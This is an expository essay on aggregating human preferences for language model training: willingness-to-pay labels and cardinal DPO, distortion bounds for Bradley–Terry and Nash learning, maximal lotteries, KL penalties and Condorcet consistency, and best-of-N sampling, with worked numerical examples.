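The scale would be a problem even if everyone agreed. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) start from a single preference between whole models. They interpret it as the developer's and say explicitly that they are not aggregating a group's preferences. They prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred feasible model using only comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

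The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to a medical question and the second writes the better slogan. One developer values the medical improvement at 100 and the better slogan at 0.2, while another, who runs an advertising agency, reverses these values. They agree on which response is better for each prompt, so they produce identical comparison data. An algorithm must therefore return the same model to both, and one developer will get the model they value less.

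The theorem rules out recovering the ratios between gaps from comparisons of single responses, one prompt at a time. A developer could recover them from enough choices between two models, or between a certain response and a gamble, even though these choices are also ordinal judgments.

Whitfill and Slocum also determine how much of the reward a preference between models fixes. A model assigns a lottery over responses to every prompt, just as an "act" in decision theory assigns a lottery over outcomes to every state of the world. A known theorem about acts then shows that a preference satisfies the four assumptions above if and only if some reward represents it, in the sense that the preferred model always has the higher total expected reward. Two rewards *r* and *r*′ represent the same preference exactly when

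$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

Both expected rewards are linear in the model's probabilities, so an increasing function that turns one into the other must also be linear, which gives the single multiplier *a*. The constant *b*(*x*) can differ between prompts because every model answers every prompt, so adding 10 to all the rewards on one prompt adds 10 to every model's total.

These are the same changes that leave the optimal policy unchanged when the developer also multiplies β by *a*. A preference between models therefore determines everything about the gaps that matters for KL-regularized training, except their size relative to β. The axioms, by contrast, allow a different multiplier for every prompt, and each set of multipliers can represent a different preference between models.

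Ordinary training makes such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Vote shares don't measure how much is at stake in a choice, even for one person. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. A Bradley–Terry fit would give the two pairs about the same reward gap, although far more depends on the choice of medical advice.

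### Asking what an improvement is worth

To measure preference strength, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers for more than 25,000 judgments of willingness to pay. A labeler sees two responses, picks the better one and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. This took about 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. They then fit the reward by least squares, so that the reward gaps between responses match the stated amounts as closely as possible. Cardinal DPO, a version of DPO, fits the policy's implicit reward in the same way.

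The paper's most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labelers to say which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO and ordinary DPO then each set the weights for a mixture of the two models, based on the labelers' judgments of individual responses. Over 401 trials, cardinal DPO put more weight on the preferred model 90.3% of the time, and ordinary DPO did so 83.3% of the time.

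The whole difference comes from the 48 trials in which the methods disagreed. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of these and ordinary DPO in 16. The numbers add up to more than 48 because both methods count as right when the labeler is indifferent. The result supports the theory, but the researchers piloted several ways of arranging the labeling and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

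In a simulated test, cardinal DPO used the exact difference in reward between two responses, as scored by a reward model, while ordinary DPO used only which response scored higher. A 7-billion-parameter model's average ground-truth reward was 50% higher when it was trained with the reward differences. This shows how much these differences can help when they contain no noise.

The last experiment trained the same kind of model on the real willingness-to-pay data:

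| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO gets about as many comparisons right as ordinary DPO, but it does better on the ones people would pay more for and worse on style. One would expect this if the stated amounts carry information about importance. The evidence from Arena-Hard is weaker, because both models lose almost every contest and the paper gives no margin of error for these figures. The choice of β also has a large effect. At β = 0.01, cardinal DPO favours the preferred response 65% of the time and ordinary DPO 50%, but at β = 0.25 both do so only 34% of the time, which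 is worse than guessing.

Whitfill and Slocum offer two further arguments that the Bradley–Terry model does not capture preference strength. Cardinal DPO predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO, although it had the advantage of training on payments. They also observe that the distribution of amounts is more peaked than the logistic curve. But the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model describes the noise when people compare a single pair of responses, not how gaps vary from pair to pair, so the shape of this distribution does not test the model.

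#### Whether money measures strength

The method assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is five times as good as one worth $1. This is a reasonable approximation for one developer and small sums. The payments were hypothetical, so people may have overstated them. Overstating every amount by the same factor wouldn't change the preference between models, but exaggerating more on some topics than on others could.

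Willingness to pay gives a common unit for a group's preferences, but the problem of comparing people returns because this measure gives more weight to those who can afford to pay more. Suppose a wealthy annotator would pay $50 for the thorough answer and a poor one would pay $10 for the short answer. Adding up the amounts favours the thorough answer, but the poor annotator may need the short one more.

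Whitfill and Slocum partly avoid this by dividing each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. They justify the division by their uniqueness theorem, but the theorem allows only one multiplier for the whole reward, and this procedure uses a different one for each labeler. Only one labeler judged each pair in the training data. If one labeler got medical questions worth about $50 and another got style questions worth about $1, the division would make the two sets equally important, erasing the difference the method was meant to measure. When prompts are assigned at random, the division mainly corrects for labelers who use larger or smaller numbers. For a group, it would also treat everyone's preferences as equally strong on average.

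### How much welfare the votes can lose

If comparisons can't identify the response with the highest average utility, a method that relies on them may choose a worse one. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure how much worse. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best option, and a distortion of 2 means it may lose half of the available welfare.

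*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) recounts the classical result that no deterministic voting rule has bounded distortion without assumptions about utilities. Restricting the utilities bounds the distortion of some rules, but every Condorcet-consistent rule still has infinite distortion under the usual restrictions. A response can win every majority contest when slightly more than half of the annotators barely prefer it, even if the rest lose a great deal.

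Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain better guarantees by assuming that choices are noisy. Each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers *y* to *z* with probability Λ(*s*(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))). The number *s* measures how sharply choices follow utilities. (The paper writes it as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The results depend on the quantity

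$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

If people choose their best response over their worst 99% of the time, *s* is about 4.6 and *D*(*s*) is about 2.34. As *s* approaches zero, *D*(*s*) approaches 1. Vote shares give more information about preference strength when choices are noisier, because the logistic function is nearly linear for small arguments and the shares then track average utilities. But the developer then needs many more votes to measure the shares accurately.

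| Method | No KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward learning | More than *D*(*s*), at most *D*(*s*)² | Grows exponentially in *s* |
| Nash learning | Exactly *D*(*s*) | Exactly *D*(*s*) |
| Any method, one comparison per annotator | At least *D*(*s*) | At least *D*(*s*) |

Nash learning picks a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average in a vote. DPO has the same distortion as Bradley–Terry reward learning in this setting. For large *s*, reward learning without a constraint has a distortion of at least about *s*, twice the value for Nash learning.

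The lower bound for every method comes from a population in which all votes are tied. Suppose *s* = 4.6 and 19% of annotators get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The remaining 81% get nothing from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. When the special response is compared with any other, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel almost exactly, so every vote is tied. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08. The votes don't distinguish the special response from the others, so when there are many responses, any method will probably miss it and lose a factor of about 2.3 in average utility.

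The upper bound for Nash learning takes one inequality. Let ℓ = (Λ(*s*) − ½)/*s*, the slope of the straight line between the ends of the logistic curve on this range. For any utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1,

$$\Lambda\big(s(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; s\left(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\right).$$

Let *u* be an annotator's utility for a response from the Nash policy and *v* their utility for one from the best allowed policy, and average both sides over annotators and responses. The left side becomes the Nash policy's vote share minus one-half, which is at least zero because no allowed policy beats it. The right side is therefore also at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, and this ratio is *D*(*s*).

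*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) improves the upper bound for the Borda rule to 2*D*(*s*) when annotators give full rankings with the same kind of noise. At *s* = 10, this lowers the bound from 25 to 10. The paper proves the same bound for the Copeland rule. Relabelling by majority follows this rule, so replacing vote shares with majority labels doesn't worsen the guarantee, even though it discards the margins.

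#### Why a KL constraint can make reward learning much worse

Without a constraint, only the top of the ranking matters. With one, the reward also has to be right about the responses that the reference policy can reach. Gölz and colleagues prove the exponential bound with three responses, which can be illustrated at *s* = 4.6:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 96% of annotators | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
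| Utility for 4% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Share of votes against R | 4.6% | 4.9% | – |

P gets 70% of the votes in a direct comparison with Q. But suppose almost every comparison the developer collects involves R. The Bradley–Terry fit then depends on how P and Q do against R. Q does slightly better against R, so Q gets the higher reward.

This would do no harm if the model could give R. But suppose the reference policy gives P and Q half of the time each and R almost never. A KL budget of ln 2 then lets the policy move entirely to P or entirely to Q, but hardly at all to R. Reward learning moves it to Q, with an average utility of 0.04 instead of 0.21. In the same construction at *s* = 10, the loss can reach a factor of about 640. If the developer samples the two responses of each pair jointly rather than independently, the distortion has no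 upper limit.

The example needs a large mismatch between the responses being compared and those the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match, which is closer to common practice. They say this case is difficult because a bound has to account for the rewards' magnitudes as well as their order. The exponential bound may not be typical, since Halpern and colleagues cite Oko and others' 2026 follow-up, whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

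The guarantee for Nash learning also holds for training with a KL penalty. The resulting policy achieves at least 1/*D*(*s*) of the average utility of any policy no further from the reference policy.

Worst-case bounds don't show what happens on ordinary data. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Even in the worst-served group, the distortion of Nash learning was only 1.28, and a method that could give different groups different lotteries reduced it to 1.08. Four coffees are a very small problem, and people may disagree more mildly about coffee than about politics.

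The framework also assumes that utilities are comparable between people. It puts everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1 and gives everyone the same *s*, so it uses the consistency of a person's choices to measure how much they care. An annotator who reads carefully and never changes their mind would appear to have stronger preferences than a careless one. Robbins's objection applies to this step as much as to adding up money.

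### What more informative questions reveal

With one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same even split of answers as one divided equally between strong opposing preferences. The developer could tell them apart by putting the same comparison to each person twice, if the two answers were independent. Indifferent people would repeat their first answer half of the time, while people who choose their favourite with 99% reliability would repeat it 98% of the time.

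People might remember a repeated question, so the practical proposals ask about different pairs. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that, under fairly mild conditions on how utilities depend on the responses' features, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the full distribution of preference types. The developer could then optimize any chosen measure of welfare. For example, one response might be worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off can now choose the first. Another result shows that asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal almost as much.

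Response times may also help, and many labeling tools could record them at no extra cost. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better for them and slowly when the two are close. But long responses also take time to read, and some annotators are faster than others, so the developer would have to separate these effects from the effect of preference strength.

Extra data help only if the method is allowed to use them. Gölz and colleagues show that even with two or more comparisons per annotator, the lower bound of *D*(*s*) still applies to every voting rule that avoids Condorcet losers, the responses that lose to every other response by majority. The proof slightly changes the population in which all votes were tied, so that the special response narrowly loses every contest. Its average utility is still about 2.3 times that of the others at *s* = 4.6. A developer with a second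 answer from each annotator might detect the minority's strong preference, but could act on it only by favouring a response that a majority rejects in every comparison.

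## Axioms for the trained policy and axioms that mention magnitudes

Researchers have responded to the mismatch between ranking and scale by writing axioms for the policy and axioms that mention the sizes of rewards. A developer can also use procedures that ignore those sizes.

### Maximal lotteries

Since a policy is a lottery over responses, a developer can ask for a good lottery directly and skip the reward. The vote shares give each pair of responses a margin, *M*(*y*, *z*) = *p*(*y* ≻ *z*) − *p*(*z* ≻ *y*). A lottery π is maximal if, for every other lottery π′,

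$$\sum_{y,z} \pi(y)\,\pi'(z)\,M(y,z) \;\ge\; 0.$$

A lottery π is maximal if no rival lottery beats it on average. Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn developed the idea in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) describes them as the equilibrium strategies of a game in which two players each choose a lottery and the margin is the payoff. Linear programming finds them efficiently. Machine learning researchers also call them von Neumann winners.

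In the five-annotator example, A has a margin of 0.2 over both B and C. Any lottery that sometimes picks B or C therefore loses on average to one that always picks A, so the only maximal lottery picks A with probability 1. The same argument works for any Condorcet winner.

When majorities form a cycle, a maximal lottery mixes responses. Suppose two annotators rank three other responses D, E, F, two rank them F, D, E, and one ranks them E, F, D. D beats E by 4 to 1, E beats F by 3 to 2, and F beats D by 3 to 2. The maximal lottery gives D and E 20% each and F 60%, because each response then has an average vote margin of zero against the mixture. F gets a high probability because it beats D, whose large win over E keeps E's probability low.

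Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that developers should train language models towards maximal lotteries. They cite a theorem that no other lottery rule satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to lotteries. Some of the axioms for lotteries constrain magnitudes. For example, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) uses cloning-consistency, which requires that adding a copy of one option leave the probabilities of the others unchanged. Halpern and colleagues note that the maximal lottery is unique apart from degenerate ties, so on most profiles the rule leaves no scale to choose.

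### Nash learning and its penalty

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turns this into a training method. Its preference model predicts which of two responses to a prompt people will prefer. The training objective is a policy that no other policy beats on average. For a single prompt, such a policy is a maximal lottery.

In practice developers add a KL penalty here too. With a coefficient τ, which plays the part of β, the first player's payoff becomes

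$$P(\pi \succ \pi') \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;+\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where *P*(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a response from π beats one from π′. Let *W*(*y*, π′) be the win rate of response *y* against π′, counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win. For a fixed opponent, the player faces the usual training objective with *W* in place of the reward, so the formula for the optimal policy applies. At equilibrium both players use the same policy π\*, which therefore satisfies

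$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(z)} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)} \;=\; \frac{W(y,\pi^*) - W(z,\pi^*)}{\tau}.$$

The policy appears on both sides, so a developer has to solve for it. Vojnović proves that repeatedly recomputing the win rates and reweighting the reference policy converges quickly when τ is above one-half. With τ = 1 and the usual reference probabilities, a single update gives 5.4%, 21.9% and 72.7% for A, B and C, already close to the equilibrium:

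| Response | Reference probability | Win rate against the equilibrium | Equilibrium probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.594 | 0.056 | 1.12 |
| B | 0.150 | 0.857 | 0.218 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.800 | 0.385 | 0.726 | 0.91 |

The probability of A, the Condorcet winner, barely rises, and B's rises proportionally more. KL-regularized training with β = 1 would produce the same policy from rewards of 0.594, 0.857 and 0.385, which rank B first. The density ratios therefore fail majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency, although the rule would always answer A without the penalty.

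The cause is the opponent. Under a strong penalty it still gives C most of the time, and B beats C unanimously while A beats C by only 3 to 2. In this example

$$W(A,\pi) - W(B,\pi) = 0.1 - 0.5\,\pi(C),$$

so A gains on B only if the equilibrium gives C less than 20%. As τ grows, the opponent approaches the reference policy, and the density ratios follow each response's win rate against the reference. That win rate is a Borda score that weights each opponent by its reference probability. Nash learning with a heavy penalty thus behaves much like the reward learning it was meant to replace.

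A weaker penalty brings the Condorcet winner back:

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 21.8% | 72.6% |
| 0.144 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% | 58.1% | 10.2% |
| 0.05 | 60.6% | 35.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

A starts to gain on B when τ falls below about 0.144, and it becomes the most likely response when τ falls below about 0.068. These thresholds depend on the reference policy. If the reference policy gave C a probability of at most 20%, A would gain the most at every τ, because the equilibrium always makes C less likely.

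How small τ has to be also depends on the size of the majority. With two responses and a vote share *p* for the first, the condition simplifies to a shift in log-odds of (*p* − ½)/τ. A 3 to 2 vote gives a gap of 0.1 and a unanimous vote gives 0.5, whereas under Bradley–Terry the gaps are 0.41 and infinity. If the earlier 200-token response, which has a reference probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, beats every alternative by 3 to 2, a developer needs a τ of about 0.0007 to give it half the probability.

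Vojnović calls a policy an approximate maximal lottery if no rival beats it by more than a small slack. The equilibrium condition implies that a rival policy *q* can win at most

$$\tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

of its comparisons with π\*. For the rival that always answers A, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3.0. The guarantee says nothing at τ = 1, where A in fact wins 59% of the time. At τ = 0.01 it limits A to 53%.

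*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that methods which converge to the equilibrium of the penalized game don't reflect people's true preferences. Other methods reach the original game's equilibrium only as an average over many training steps, which requires more storage and more computation at inference, so the paper proposes an algorithm whose final policy converges to it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that RLHF with a substantial penalty aims at a midpoint between the preference data and an unaligned pretrained model. The same argument applies to Nash learning. Without the penalty, however, the policy loses some protection against errors in the preference model.

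### What regularization gains

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, while the Borda rule still fails key axioms when regularized. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) summarize related results by Korkmaz, possibly from the same work, which cover independence of irrelevant alternatives, population consistency, a regularized Pareto property and approximate strategy-proofness. Condorcet consistency isn't on their list, so the example doesn't contradict these results, even though they seem to support the opposite conclusion.

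Population consistency means that if two groups of annotators would each produce the same policy π\*, pooling them also produces it. This holds because pooling averages the two groups' win rates, and if π\* satisfies the equilibrium condition for each set of win rates, it also satisfies it for their average.

A Pareto property also follows, provided that it concerns density ratios. Suppose everyone prefers *y* to *z*. Then *y* does at least as well as *z* against every third response, and it wins their direct comparison, so

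$$W(y,\pi^*) - W(z,\pi^*) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(\pi^*(y)+\pi^*(z)\big) > 0.$$

The equilibrium therefore raises the odds of *y* against *z* at every τ, but it doesn't necessarily make *y* more likely than *z*. At τ = 1, the policy still gives C more than three times as often as B, even though all five annotators prefer B to C.

Approximate strategy-proofness limits what an annotator can gain by misreporting. Regularization helps because the policy then changes gradually with the votes. Without a penalty, the maximal lottery for two responses jumps from one to the other when the vote moves from 51% to 49%. Ma and colleagues prove for a class of strongly convex penalties that small changes in the payoffs can cause only small changes in the equilibrium. The same reasoning works for the KL penalty and gives

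$$\sum_y |\pi_1(y)-\pi_2(y)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau}\,\max_{y,z}|p_1(y\succ z)-p_2(y\succ z)|.$$

One annotator among 100 can change each vote share by at most 0.01, so at τ = 1 the probabilities change by at most 0.01 in total. At τ = 0.01 the limit is 1, which is half the largest possible total change. A developer who lowers τ to favour the Condorcet winner also weakens this limit on a single annotator's influence.

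Nash learning violates independence of irrelevant alternatives if the axiom requires the odds of A against B to stay the same when C is added. With τ = 1, it would raise those odds from 0.33 to 0.37 if A and B were the only responses, but it lowers them to 0.26 when C is included. The axiom could still hold for comparisons between whole policies, because whether one policy beats another in the penalized game depends only on the votes between the responses they give and on their divergences from the reference.

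In that game, the equilibrium is undefeated by definition. A developer who counts closeness to the reference as part of what the group wants could therefore accept the result. A developer who sees the penalty as a safeguard against model error has less reason to accept it, since the ballots favour A and the penalty outweighs them.

### The payoffs are also a choice

The game needs a number for each comparison, and both maximal lotteries and Nash learning take it from the vote share. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, several authors instead use only the sign of the margin, so all majority wins count the same. More generally, a developer could replace each margin *M* with *g*(*M*), where *g* is positive for positive margins and *g*(−*M*) = −*g*(*M*).

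Without a penalty, every such *g* keeps Condorcet consistency, because the Condorcet winner still has a positive payoff against every other response. It also keeps Smith consistency, which requires all the probability to fall in the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. This holds because the equilibrium of the game played only within that set at least ties with every response inside and beats every response outside, so it beats any lottery that puts weight outside.

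The two axioms don't determine how probability divides within a cycle. In the example with D, E and F, using the margins gives 20%, 20% and 60%, while using only the signs of the margins gives each response one-third.

With a penalty, *g* matters even when there is a Condorcet winner. For the five annotators, A gains on B exactly when the equilibrium probability of C is below *g*(0.2)/*g*(1). With vote shares this limit is 20%. With signs it is 100%, so A always gains the most. Counting a majority win as 1 and a loss as 0 gives these policies for A, B and C:

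| τ | Payoff from vote shares | Payoff from majority results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6%, 21.8%, 72.6% | 8.1%, 21.0%, 70.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.7%, 58.1%, 10.2% | 88.9%, 2.7%, 8.4% |

With an odd number of annotators, majority payoffs give density ratios that satisfy all four axioms at every τ. Whenever an axiom requires *y* to rank above *z*, *y* beats *z* and everything that *z* beats. The win rate of *y* therefore exceeds that of *z* by at least half the combined probability of *y* and *z*, as in the Pareto argument.

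This repairs the order but again leaves the size open. Both policies in the right-hand column pass, although one usually gives the clumsy answer and the other the thorough one. Like relabelling by majority, majority payoffs discard the margins.

#### Probabilities in proportion to support

An axiom can also constrain the probabilities directly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim et al., 2026) introduces population-proportional alignment, which ties the policy to the share of the population that holds each set of preferences. The paper's algorithm also satisfies monotonicity, Pareto efficiency and a bound on manipulation. In the five-annotator example, three people rank A first and two rank B first, so the strictest form of proportionality would give A 60% and B 40%. Because these probabilities depend only on the first-choice shares, no increasing transformation of the reward could change them.

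Such a policy fails Condorcet consistency. Kim et al. offer a relaxation that trades off proportionality against choosing the Condorcet winner, but the developer must choose one more number to set how far to relax.

Vote shares also don't determine the population shares. Every pair is tied if half of the annotators rank A, B, C and the rest rank C, B, A, but also if half rank B, A, C and the rest rank C, A, B. Proportionality requires an even mixture of A and C in the first case and of B and C in the second. The developer would need to know which comparisons came from the same person, or accept a range of possible populations.

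### Robustness to near-copies

A different kind of axiom applies to the reward but mentions its values. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and how many reach the annotators depends mostly on sampling. In the five-annotator example, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. Suppose the developer adds three near-copies of A, comparisons among the copies count as ties, and the annotators' opinions of A and B stay the same. A's Borda score rises to 2.7 and B's to 2.6, so the fit now ranks A first.

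Procaccia and colleagues propose an axiom against this. Let ρ(*y*, *y*′) measure the distance between two responses. As Halpern and colleagues state the requirement, for every δ > 0 there must be an ε > 0 such that adding any *y*′ within ε of an existing response *y* has two effects:

- *y* and *y*′ receive rewards within δ of each other.
- The reward of every response that was already there changes by at most δ.

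Standard Bradley–Terry fitting violates the second condition. The proposed repair gives each response a weight *w*(*y*), the share of the response space that lies closer to *y* than to any other candidate. Near-copies then divide one region's weight between them. The new loss applies these weights to the comparisons and to the penalty on squared rewards:

$$-\sum_{y\neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,p(y\succ z)\,\ln\Lambda\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

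If similar responses get similar votes (formally, if the vote shares are Lipschitz continuous in the responses), the fitted reward is robust for any λ above zero.

Setting the derivative to zero shows what the repair does to the ranking:

$$\sum_{z\neq y} w(z)\,\Lambda\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \lambda\, r(y) \;=\; \sum_{z\neq y} w(z)\,p(y\succ z).$$

The Borda score uses the weights instead of counting responses. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, B stays first no matter how many near-copies of A the developer adds.

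The weighted rule is still not Condorcet consistent, and it depends on how the developer measures distance. If B and C, the two short answers, lie so close together that A's region covers more than 60% of the space and B and C split the rest equally, A ranks first. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that the guarantee holds relative to a fixed geometry, so the developer still has to specify which responses count as similar.

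#### The multiplier survives

The axiom limits changes in the reward to δ, but it doesn't fix a unit because it must hold for every δ. If a rule *F* satisfies it, so does the rule that returns 1,000 times *F*'s reward, because the ε that keeps changes in *F*'s reward within δ/1,000 keeps changes in the larger reward within δ. A rule that gives every response a reward of zero also satisfies the axiom.

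Some changes to the reward's shape, such as cubing it, also preserve robustness. In the equation above, the weighted sums differ by at most 1, so no reward can exceed 1/λ in absolute value. Cubing is uniformly continuous on a bounded interval, meaning that if two rewards are close enough, their cubes are as close as one likes, wherever the rewards lie in the interval. The cubed reward is therefore robust too. Cubing keeps every ranking but changes the ratios between gaps.

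Changing λ has a similar effect. With equal weights for A, B and C, B's reward exceeds C's by 0.27 at λ = 1, 1.00 at λ = 0.1 and 1.46 at λ = 0.01. At β = 1, training on these rewards would multiply the odds of B against C by 1.3, 2.7 and 4.3, respectively.

The axiom does rule out some ways of setting the scale, such as standardizing rewards over the list of candidates, which makes every gap depend on how many copies the list contains. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.82, so standardizing turns each gap of 1 into 1.22. Adding seven copies of C lowers the standard deviation to 0.64 and raises those gaps to 1.56. A robust rule can use any scale, as long as adding copies doesn't change it.

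Maximal lotteries handle exact copies well, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are. A KL penalty also helps with this. If the votes barely distinguish two near-copies and the reference policy divides the original response's probability between them, the bound on changes in the equilibrium implies that the other probabilities barely change.

### Procedures that use only the ranking

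A developer can also keep the reward and discard its sizes after fitting. Best-of-*N* sampling does this, because it only needs to know which of *N* reference responses scores highest. For a reward that ranks A over B over C, the probabilities depend only on *N* and the reference policy:

| *N* | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 40.5% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 2.8% |
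| 64 | 96.2% | 3.8% | under 0.01% |

C is the most likely answer up to *N* = 4, B from 5 to 12, and A from 13 onwards. Varying *N* produces the same three favourites that different reward gaps produced under KL-regularized training.

Best-of-*N* policies also pass the axioms. If the reference policy produces a given response or a worse one with probability *u*, then best-of-*N* returns that response or a worse one with probability *u^N*. Each response's density ratio is therefore the average slope of *u^N* over the interval of *u* that the response covers. When *N* is at least 2, the slope rises with *u*, so better responses have higher ratios. The ballots are compatible with any such *N*.

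The axioms also allow procedures other than taking the best response. For example, a developer could draw four responses and toss a coin to choose between the top two. Like best-of-4, this procedure uses only ranks and puts the density ratios in the right order, but it gives A 10%, B 29% and C 61%, while best-of-4 gives them 18.5%, 40.5% and 41%.

Still, using one *N* for every prompt leaves only a single whole number to choose, where a reward could otherwise have arbitrary gaps on each prompt. Best-of-*N* takes extra computation, because the developer must generate *N* responses for each answer or train a model to imitate the result. It also limits how far the policy can move, since no response can become more than *N* times as likely as it was. If the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in a million times, best-of-64 will give it at most 64 times in a million.

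Because the procedure ignores margins, it can be very sensitive to close votes. Suppose one of the three annotators who want thoroughness switches to the ranking B, C, A. The majority ranking becomes B, C, A, and a reward that follows it puts A last. With *N* = 64, A's probability falls from 96% to almost zero. In Nash learning with vote shares and τ = 1, the same change lowers A's probability from 5.6% to 4.6%.
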